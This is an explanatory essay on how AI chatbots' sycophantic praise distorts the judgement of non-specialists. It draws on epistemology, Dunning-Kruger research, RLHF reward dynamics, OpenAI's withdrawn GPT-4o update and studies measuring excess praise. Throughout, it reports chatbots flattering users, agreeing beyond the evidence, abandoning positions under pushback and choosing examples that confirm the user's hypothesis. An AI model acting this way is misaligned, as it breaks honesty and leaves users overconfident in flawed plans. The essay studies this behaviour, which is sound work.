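# How AI feedback affects the judgement of people without domain expertise, and how calibration can be restored

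## Judging work outside one's own expertise

People now ask AI chatbots to assess work they cannot assess themselves. For example, a manager with a background in sales drafts a plan to move her company's customer records to a new database and asks a chatbot whether the plan is sound. The chatbot calls it excellent, praises the order of the steps and suggests two small improvements. She asked because she cannot tell a good migration plan from a bad one, so she has no way to judge the chatbot's answer.

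The manager is a non-specialist here because she lacks the knowledge to assess this piece of work, even if she is skilled in other fields. A surgeon reading a software contract is in the same position. The manager can err through overreliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong, or underreliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. If she decides to disbelieve everything a chatbot tells her, she will avoid overreliance but will also reject correct output.

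Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports, makes praise especially hard to use. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from hallucination, the production of statements with no basis in reality. A sycophantic answer leans towards pleasing the user but may contain no false statements. They also distinguish it from human flattery. A subordinate flatters to get ahead, and colleagues in the room may notice and laugh. A chatbot's agreement comes instead from training data, optimisation objectives and design choices, and the user is usually alone with it, so no one else is there to notice.

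The manager needs an independent test of the plan, one whose result doesn't depend on her wishes or on the chatbot that praised it. She could try the plan on a copy of the database, for example, but asking the chatbot whether it is sure would not be an independent test.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can fail through poor calibration or poor discrimination, which are easily confused. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right. A perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements is correct about 70% of the time (Koch, 2026, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*). Discrimination is the ability to tell good work from bad, or right answers from wrong ones, whatever the level of confidence.

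The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the judgement proves right and 0 if it proves wrong. Lower is better. Suppose the manager approves ten plans, says each time that she is 90% sure the plan will work, and six of them work. Each success leaves a gap of 0.1, or 0.01 when squared, and each failure a gap of 0.9, or 0.81 squared. The score is

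(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33.

Had she said 60% each time, the squared gaps would have been 0.16 and 0.36:

(6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

At 90% confidence, the manager did worse than someone with no opinion would have done by answering 50% to every question, which always scores 0.25.

The whole improvement from 0.33 to 0.24 comes from calibration, because she still gives every plan the same number, 60%, and has no idea which four will fail. If she instead gives five plans 80%, and four of those work, and gives the other five 40%, and two of those work, six plans still succeed and she is still perfectly calibrated. Her score falls further, to 0.20, because she is now discriminating between better and worse plans. So a warning that makes people less sure of everything can repair their calibration without helping them pick out the bad plans. Likewise, praise that raises confidence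 equally in good and bad plans damages calibration without changing discrimination.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

Plato raises the manager's difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Alvin Goldman is less pessimistic in *Experts* (2001). He argues that a novice faced with two experts who disagree can still gather evidence about the experts themselves, though she has no usable opinion of her own on the question and no time to become an expert before she must decide. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of this approach, grants that the alternative of settling the disputed issue oneself is extremely unpromising.

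Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts offer, agreement by other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. An AI's praise can supply arguments and can look like agreement by other experts. The other three have to come from outside the conversation.

Arguments are the source of evidence that a chatbot provides most. Goldman thinks novices have difficulty assessing them because most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can check whether they are true. Outsiders can check exoteric statements, but these are seldom enough to support the conclusion. A novice can still learn something by watching two experts argue. If one offers a rebuttal to every point and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise,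 even if the novice can't judge the rebuttals. Quick, smooth delivery is much weaker evidence, because witnesses can be coached to speak that way.

The manager hears only the chatbot's smooth account, with no rival to expose its gaps. She could raise objections herself, but Du and colleagues point to studies in which language models often gave up a position once the user pressed them. If the chatbot drops its view of the plan after she objects, she has learned little about the plan.

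The value of agreement as evidence depends on its independence. A second opinion counts only if its holder is more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is reliable, a thousand followers add no evidence beyond his own word. The same holds for a follower who repeats the guru's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%, if he does so equally often when the opinion is true and when it is false. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

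When the chatbot agrees with the manager that her plan is good, its verdict counts as a second opinion only to the extent that it would have been less likely to praise a bad plan. Its praise is some evidence for the plan if it raises more objections to bad plans than to good ones, but no evidence if it calls every plan excellent. The manager cannot tell from a single conversation which kind of chatbot she has.

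A chatbot's praise includes no independent assessment of the chatbot's competence. A novice can use a human expert's degrees, licences and professional ratings to see that other experts have assessed that person. The manager might find similar evidence in published tests of the model on database work, but the chatbot's own assurance that it knows about databases would not count.

A novice can often learn something about an expert's interests and biases, and Goldman regards this as one of the more accessible kinds of evidence. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A chatbot has no sponsor in quite that sense, but a user who knows about sycophancy already knows that it is biased towards whoever is asking. The manager can therefore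 use this kind of evidence, and it lowers the value of the chatbot's praise. Goldman adds that a bias is hardest to spot when it runs through a whole field, because the colleagues who might correct it share it. For the same reason, a second chatbot with similar training may be no better as a check.

The last source of evidence is the expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best of all. He argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's current answers can still judge some past ones, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can assess it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can) at another. Almost nobody can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who could never have diagnosed a fault can see that the car now runs. Repeated successes are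 unlikely to be luck, because the questions often have thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine among tens of thousands.

The manager cannot tell from one piece of praise how reliable the chatbot is. She could build a track record by writing down its verdict on each plan and later comparing it with what happened, but she would have to look at the failures as well as the successes. A chatbot that praised all ten plans in the earlier example would be right about six of them, but its praise would not help her decide which plans to drop. She would also need ten plans and the time to see them through. Goldman concedes that track records can be hard to check, since a juror listening to two expert witnesses cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each has been right.

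### Cognitive islands

Track records help outsiders judge experts only where outsiders can eventually recognise good results, and in some fields they may never be able to. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if it produces results whose success an ordinary adult can recognise. Car repair and aeronautical engineering are both obvious, the latter because planes rarely crash. He calls a field "subtle" if no such test exists. For example, Nguyen, who is untrained in number theory, cannot tell a good proof in that field from mechanically generated garbage.

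A subtle field may still be linked to an obvious one. Outsiders cannot check particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and outsiders can see that reactors run. A field is a cognitive island if it is both subtle and isolated, meaning it has no test of its own and no link to a field that has one. Only people who already have expertise in such a field can recognise it in others. Nguyen's likeliest candidates are morality and aesthetics, with philosophy as a possible third. He also describes near-islands, or "cognitive swamps", where tests exist but are so hard to find or read that the field works like an island for a time. His example, taken from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, is high finance before the mortgage crash.

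The database plan can be checked against its results. Once the migration has run, anyone can see whether customer records are missing, though by then the money has been spent. A business plan whose results will take five years to appear is harder to check, and a new theory of consciousness may well have no results to check it against. The harder a piece of work is to check, the fewer independent standards a non-specialist has for judging whether praise of it is deserved.

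Nguyen thinks advice on islands can still be useful, because most people who seek it are partial experts. He is replying to Michael Cholbi, who argued that anyone able to recognise a moral expert has no need of one. If an adviser keeps producing arguments that a student, on reflection, finds better than his own, the student has good reason to think the adviser knows more. This works only if the student's judgement is roughly sound to begin with. If it is badly wrong, he will find bad arguments convincing, choose advisers who supply them, and grow surer of his mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, which can form without laziness or malice.

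Its three conditions are that a person relies on others to check his beliefs, uses those same beliefs to choose them, and has no check independent of his own abilities. A user who comes to trust a chatbot because its answers about his theory sound right meets the first two conditions. Whether he meets the third depends on the field. Sycophancy makes his position worse than that of Nguyen's student, who had to find an adviser who agreed with him.

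### The Kruger-Dunning claim

Cognitive islands arise from how fields are built. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, the psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999) made a related claim about people. They argued that in many domains the skill needed to do well is also the skill needed to recognise good work, "one's own or anyone else's". Someone who does not know the rules of grammar, for example, will write faulty sentences and, for the same reason, fail to see the faults.

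Kruger and Dunning's best-known evidence concerns self-assessment. Cornell students took tests of humour, logic and grammar and then estimated how they compared with their peers. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. This pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, is now called the Dunning-Kruger effect.

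The main objection is statistical. Joachim Krueger (a different person from Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that regression to the mean, together with most people's habit of rating themselves above average, would produce the pattern anyway. Test scores depend partly on luck, and the bottom group includes many people who were unlucky. That bad luck doesn't affect their estimates of themselves, which therefore land nearer the average. If every student guessed the 65th percentile, those at the 12th would overestimate themselves by 53 points and those at the 88th would underestimate themselves by 23. This is close to the published pattern, even though no student in the example has more insight than any other. Burson, Larrick and Klayman added in 2006 that everybody guesses low on tasks that seem hard, and the best performers then misjudge their rank most.

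Kruger and Dunning had foreseen the first objection and ran an experiment to test it. They had 140 students solve ten logic problems, then gave half of them a ten-minute lesson in solving such problems. The test scores were already fixed, so regression would not be expected to change self-estimates. Yet weak students who took the lesson lowered their estimates of their own scores from 5.3 correct answers to 1.0, while weak students who did not take it raised theirs slightly. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), a team that included Kruger and Dunning, extended this defence in *Why the unskilled are unaware*. They corrected for the unreliability of the tests, studied real course exams and debate tournaments, and offered incentives for accurate estimates, but still found that poor performers overestimated themselves.

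Researchers disagree about whether the Dunning-Kruger effect shows that low performers have less insight into their own ability. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, collected 151 valid datasets from students and graduates who solved visual puzzles. They measured skill on one set of puzzles and self-assessment on another, which removes much of the effect of regression to the mean, and asked for a confidence rating after every puzzle in the second set. Poor performers were appropriately less confident than good ones, and the Dunning-Kruger pattern came from differences in the scores themselves rather than in insight. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, also explain the pattern without any psychological deficit. But Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports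 insensitivity to evidence*, conclude that low performers are worse at telling whether they got an answer right.

The narrower claim, that poor performers are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, holds up better against this evidence than the popular version of the effect, in which the most ignorant people are the most confident. McIntosh and colleagues themselves found that poor performers' confidence ratings carried less information about which answers were right, though they found no sign that these people made worse use of the information they had. Kruger and Dunning also reported a result in 1999 that does not depend on self-estimates. They asked the 17 weakest and 19 strongest students from their grammar study to mark five other students' tests. The strong students' marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the weak students. The groups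 were small, but the exercise is close to the manager's task of assessing work in a subject they have not mastered.

The paper states limits to this claim. Basketball coaches can recognise good play they could never produce, and art appraisers can judge calligraphy without a steady hand. People also know that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs, because overestimating an ability requires enough knowledge to suggest an answer. The manager may therefore be realistic about her grasp of databases, and that is why she turns to the chatbot.

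Kruger and Dunning also asked how students could reach university without discovering that their grammar was weak. Part of their answer was that people seldom hear anything negative about their abilities from others in everyday life. A chatbot that overpraises their work is one more source of feedback that does not point out their weaknesses.

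## How AI systems come to praise work beyond its merit

A chatbot can please its user by agreeing, validating or praising. Suppose the manager writes that her staff can move all the customer records in one weekend, and that the idea makes her nervous. The chatbot agrees if it accepts that one weekend is realistic, validates if it tells her that anyone would be nervous, and praises if it calls the plan excellent. Praise is a positive evaluation of the user, their effort or their work. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise* that a model can do one of these without the others, for example by rejecting a user's conclusion but calling the reasoning brilliant. They define sycophantic praise as praise greater than the quality of the work and the user's expected ability warrant.

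Most of the evidence on how training produces sycophancy concerns agreement rather than praise, so applying it to praise is partly an inference.

### From ratings to rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it on example conversations with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Human approval shapes the model most directly in a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

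RLHF begins with people who compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the most common version, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and r is the score. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nothing in this process checks whether an answer is true, apart from the raters' own judgement.

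A slight preference for agreeable answers can grow during the last step of training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β is the strength of the training and r is the reward model's score for the answer, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. As an example with invented numbers, a model might accept a user's mistake half the time and otherwise correct it, while the reward model scores acceptance one point higher. Acceptance then rises from 50% to 73% with β = 1, and to 88% with β = 2. If the model had originally accepted the mistake only 2% of the time, β = 1 would raise that to just 5%. This training therefore changes a model most on questions where its answers were divided at the start, and they are more likely to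 be divided on whether a plan is good than on a simple sum.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with the user. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets of candidates, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

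AI systems overpraise work partly because the people who rate their replies are often non-specialists themselves. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed crowdworkers pairs of replies to a user who held a misconception. One reply agreed persuasively, while the other corrected the user and explained why. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. On the hardest ones, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood higher almost half the time. A reward model learns from raters' choices even when the raters cannot tell which answer is right.

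In the experiment closest to the manager's case, Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. Then they asked again, adding that the user really liked the text, really disliked it, had written it or had not written it. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. All five assistants have since been superseded, but the manager gives one of the same cues whenever she writes "my plan". Du and colleagues describe AI sycophancy as mostly reactive, meaning that it tends to appear once the user has revealed a view or a feeling.

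### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how approval signals went wrong in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's shorter notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

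The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath an answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the users' clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the buttons. The person who clicks a button also wrote the prompt, so the explanation fits a conjecture that Shapira and colleagues make but do not test. They expect the bias to be strongest when the same person does both, because that person may share the mistake.

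The checks before release missed the problem largely because they too relied on approval. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. (Users elsewhere have rated an objective assistant lower.) Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for how a model behaves throughout a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

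### Sources other than human ratings

Ratings are probably only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, which came before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. For example, on a benchmark that includes emotional validation, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% before fine-tuning, 74.5% after it, and 73.7% after preference training.

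These are small models, and larger ones may develop differently. Yang and colleagues also note that larger models, which had been through preference training, wrote many of the example conversations used for fine-tuning. Human approval may therefore have influenced the small models indirectly.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the ratings themselves. In two large collections, the answer people preferred was the more agreeable one about 9 to 11 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In a third collection, the gap was only 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But when users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in votes from an open website and −2.3 points in a collection designed to sample diverse values across five countries.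 The bias thus depends heavily on who rates the answers and what they think they are judging.

Developers also use AI judges in place of human raters, and the instructions for these judges can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. A small model trained on 20 such sets of criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce this effect, so the result shows that such criteria can increase inappropriate agreement, but not how common the problem is.

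Agreement can also increase after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7.0 points on average. A chatbot with stored information about the manager's job and opinions may therefore give worse criticism of her plan than one without it.

### Measuring excess praise

Saying that a chatbot overpraises requires a standard for how much praise is right, and Vennemeyer and colleagues propose one. An AI annotator marks each sentence in a response that praises the user and scores the strength of the praise from 0 to 1. "An exceptionally insightful observation" scores higher than a plain "That's correct". The sum of these scores is the observed praise, P.

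The warranted praise, W, depends on the quality of the contribution, V, and the user's expected ability, E, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For exam questions, V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and for moral reasoning it is a score from a marking scheme. E is an estimate of how well such a person would do on such tasks. The researchers fitted a curve to responses that two of them had labelled by hand. Rounded, it is

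W = 3.2 × σ(−1.34 + 4.23 × (V − E)).

The excess is P − W, or zero if W is larger. The researchers calculate it separately for praise of the person, the process and the outcome, then take a weighted sum of the three.

Suppose the chatbot tells the manager that her plan is excellent (0.7) and that the order of the steps is strong (0.5). Both sentences praise the outcome, so P is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. The table shows the excess for three combinations of quality and expected ability. All the inputs are invented.

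| Case | V | E | Warranted praise | Observed praise | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak plan, moderate ability expected | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| Weak plan, little ability expected | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Good plan, moderate ability expected | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.20 | 0 |

The praise in the second row does not count as excessive, because the plan is better than one would expect from a beginner. That standard suits a teacher encouraging a pupil. But the plan is as weak as the one in the first row, and a manager who goes ahead because of the praise will lose just as many records. The measure can therefore miss praise that would mislead someone making a decision.

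Vennemeyer and colleagues stress that the formula also rests on a normative judgement, since cultures, professions and individuals differ about how much praise is too much. To see whether outsiders would judge praise as they did, they asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, to label responses as appropriately or excessively praising. The teachers received a definition of praise but no training in the method. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.581, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the researchers averaged 0.454, which is well above chance, but many responses must have looked excessive to one person and acceptable to another. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, human raters agreed at 0.60 on a related scale.

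Even so, the measure predicts such judgements better than the alternatives do. Given one response that the researchers had labelled excessive and one that they had not, it scored the excessive one higher about 92% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.4, when simply asked to judge, was 70%. Against the teachers' labels, the figures were 84% and 70%. Comparisons between models or subjects are safer than any single rate, because the rate depends on where the threshold is set and who applies it. In *Pander Score* (2026), for example, which used a different measure of sycophancy, changing the AI judge left the ranking of models stable but moved the scores on one scale by 6 to 34 points.

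### Checkable and interpretive subjects

Vennemeyer and colleagues applied the measure to four models' responses to simulated users ranging from a five-year-old to a professor. Excess praise appeared in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

These averages combine subjects with very different rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of responses on moral reasoning but in only 0.3% on chemistry and 1.3% on economics. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of responses on moral reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7%. The formula might exaggerate the contrast, since under it a middling argument from a capable adult warrants little praise. But the researchers' own labels, made without the formula, show a similar split. The researchers judged 49.6% of GPT-5.4's moral-reasoning responses excessive, and no more than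 2.8% in chemistry, economics or school mathematics. The contrast was milder for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 29.6% on moral reasoning and 17.0% on school mathematics.

Someone asking about strategy should expect results closer to those for moral reasoning than to the low figure for economics, which comes from multiple-choice questions with an answer key. A proposal to enter a new market has no answer key. Some parts of it can be checked, such as the arithmetic in the cash-flow table, and a chatbot may be quite strict about those, but its accuracy there is little reason to trust its opinion that the strategy is bold and well judged. Praise that described ideas as insightful, nuanced or original was most often excessive, while praise for completing a task was excessive much less often. Users are therefore most exposed to overpraise in fields where, as with Nguyen's cognitive islands, outsiders have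 the fewest ways to check it.

The amount of praise also discriminates only weakly, in the previous section's sense, between good and bad work. When Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's responses into ten groups by how much praise the situation warranted, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, while observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The upper end of the warranted scale is uncertain because the labels recorded whether praise was excessive but not whether it was too faint. The evidence is stronger at the lower end, where contributions that deserved almost no praise still received some.

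Asking the models for an opinion, as a manager does whenever they request an assessment, increased excess praise. The researchers sent each contribution once on its own and once followed by "What do you think?" Adding the question raised excess praise from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3 30B.

### Business language, business plans and newer models

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to empty statements, some philosophical and some in corporate language. In each case, the simulated user claimed to have come up with the statement and to find it profound. By the researchers' own labels, 26.2% of GPT-5.4's responses and 25.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's praised the statement excessively. For example, Claude replied to "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" that the tension between "jumble" and "balance" was genuinely interesting.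 The researchers give only combined rates for the two kinds of statement, so these figures are only a rough guide to how a chatbot would respond to an empty mission statement.

Most measurements of other 2026 models concern agreement or sycophancy in general. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the rate of inappropriate agreement without any user profile varied widely across the 14 models, from 0.18% to 47.88%. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares how ten models respond to people describing conflicts. Doubao Seed 1.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1 scored highest for sycophancy, but scores were generally low to moderate, and many models scored higher on personal conflicts than on conflicts at work. A comparison of 102 models found no upward trend in sycophancy. These studies don't establish how much the newest models overpraise work, and the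 rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not carry over to their successors.

None of these studies tested full business plans or research ideas, and the nearest evidence is anecdotal. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit posts and comments about ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. In one post, a founder who relied on ChatGPT for a startup had begun to wonder why it never objected to anything. The founder gave it weak business logic and problematic ideas on purpose, and it supported those too. The founder could recognise this praise as undeserved only because the flaws were deliberate. A single post cannot show how often ChatGPT supports bad ideas, and users who are happy with the praise have less reason to write about it.

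## Why agreement raises confidence without adding evidence

The founder who gave ChatGPT bad ideas on purpose was estimating how often it supports bad work, and the value of its support depends on that rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how. It multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how much more often the evidence appears when the plan is sound than when it is unsound:

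odds after praise = odds before praise × P(praise | sound) / P(praise | unsound)

Here P(praise | sound) means the probability of praise given a sound plan.

Suppose that 20% of the plans managers bring to a chatbot are sound, and that it praises 95% of the sound plans and 85% of the unsound ones. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 100 plans, it praises 19 of the 20 sound ones and 68 of the 80 unsound ones, so 19 of the 87 praised plans, or about 22%, are sound. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, so praise raises the chance that a plan is sound by only about two percentage points.

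A manager who believes that the chatbot praises only 20% of unsound plans expects it to praise 19 sound plans and 16 unsound ones, so she puts the chance that a praised plan is sound at 19 in 35, or about 54%. Her arithmetic is correct, and she need not be vain or hopeful to reach this answer. Her only mistake is underestimating how often the chatbot praises unsound plans. If she gives every praised plan a 54% chance of being sound when 22% of them are, her Brier score on those plans is 0.28. It would have been 0.17 if she had known how often the chatbot praises unsound plans.

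Under the same assumptions, the absence of praise is much better evidence than praise. The chatbot praises all but 13 of the 100 plans, and 12 of those 13 are unsound, so an unpraised plan has about an 8% chance of being sound.

Asking again makes the manager's error worse if she counts each answer as new evidence. Her estimate rises from 54% to 85% after a second round of praise, and to 96% after a third. But if the chatbot's later answers only repeat the first, the real chance is still 22%. The repeated answers are like Goldman's followers, whose agreement adds no evidence to what the guru says.

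### Looking for cases that fit

A chatbot usually gives more than a verdict. When the manager asks about moving the records in one weekend, it may also give reasons why this should work and describe companies that managed it. Whether these examples are evidence depends on how the chatbot chose them.

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. He told them only whether each set fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but most students guessed something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two, and proposed sets that matched their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. These always fitted, because numbers that rise by two are also in increasing order. Only six students gave the right rule at their first attempt.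 They had tried eight sets on average, while the 22 who began with a wrong rule had tried fewer than four. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which tests language models for the same habit, 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule.

Many psychologists took the result as proof of confirmation bias. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) more charitably described the students' habit as a positive test strategy, meaning that people test an idea on cases where they expect it to hold. The strategy fails when the idea is narrower than the truth. For instance, a manufacturer may believe that only television advertising sells his products when any visual advertising would. If he runs only television campaigns, they all succeed, and he never learns that magazines would have worked as well.

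In other situations, positive tests are the quickest way to find a mistake. Suppose that 20 plans in 100 are sound, and that the manager's rule of thumb picks out 20 plans, of which only 8 are sound. If she tries plans that the rule picks out, 12 in 20 will expose a mistake by failing, whereas only 12 in 80 of the rejected plans would expose one by working. Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests have this advantage whenever the thing sought is fairly rare and the rule picks out about the right number of cases.

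Results can correct a manager's mistaken belief because she does not control them, so a bad plan fails even if she believes in it. She loses that protection when a chatbot fits its examples to her belief.

### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what such examples do to a perfectly rational user. She has seen some data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She then tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h\*, picking each with the probability she gives it. An impartial chatbot ignores h\* and draws the next example, d₁, from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws from p(d | h\*), the examples one would expect if h\* were true. The user does not know this, and she updates as if the example came from the world:

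p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". She turns the right-hand side into a probability by dividing it by its total over all hypotheses, which is the probability she gave to seeing d₁ at all.

Each example adds log p(d | h) to a hypothesis's score. With an impartial chatbot, the hypothesis that best predicts real data has the highest total after many examples. If the true hypothesis is among those she considers, her belief in it approaches certainty.

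For the sycophantic chatbot, Batista and Griffiths averaged over a whole population of users who start with the same beliefs. A share p(h\* | d₀) of them state h\*, so the example d₁ turns up across the population with frequency

Σ p(d₁ | h\*) × p(h\* | d₀), summed over h\*.

This is the same quantity as the total by which each user divides. The two cancel, and the average belief in h after the conversation is

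Σ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀), summed over d₁,

because the probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to one. The average belief is exactly what it was before. Which hypothesis is true makes no difference, since the truth does not enter the calculation.

Individual users' beliefs do change, however. Suppose 1,000 managers each think it 60% likely that customers are leaving because of price and 40% likely that they are leaving because of poor service. Each manager asks a chatbot for a story about a customer who left, and the story is about either price or service. The chance of a price story is 80% if price is the real reason and 30% if service is. The chatbot chooses stories as if the manager's stated explanation were true, so the 600 managers who blame price receive 480 price stories and the 400 who blame service receive 120. By Bayes' rule, a price story raises a manager's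 belief in the price explanation to 80%, and a service story lowers it to 30%. Since 600 managers receive price stories and 400 receive service stories, the average belief is still 60%.

But the managers who blamed price now give that explanation a 70% probability on average, up from 60%. Those who blamed service now give service 55% on average, up from 40%. If each manager keeps stating the same view, more stories will leave about 600 of them certain of price and 400 certain of service, whatever the real reason is. If service had been the real reason, a single story from an impartial chatbot would have lowered the average belief in price from 60% to 45%.

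### The rule-discovery experiment

To test whether people behave this way, Batista and Griffiths adapted Wason's task for 557 online participants, who each talked to a chatbot running GPT-5.1. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Everyone began with 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, and the chatbot then gave them a new set of numbers for the next round.

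The change of rule matters because someone who guesses "rising by two" and can propose numbers could try 1, 3, 5 and learn at once that the guess is wrong, as Klayman and Ha noted of this same pair of rules. These participants could not propose numbers and saw only sets that fitted the true rule, "even numbers", so they depended on the chatbot to show them even numbers that did not rise by two. The researchers assigned them to five versions of the chatbot.

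| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sets of even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% |
| Showed sets that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about which sets to show | 11.8% |
| Showed sets that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game as default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

Random examples thus led to discovery five times as often as default GPT-5.1 did. Between the first round and the last, however, confidence fell by 56.8 points among people who saw random sets and by 20.6 among those who saw sets that did not fit their guess. It rose by 9.5 points among those who saw sets that fitted their guess and by 5.4 among those who used default GPT-5.1, even though about 94% of the default group finished with a wrong rule.

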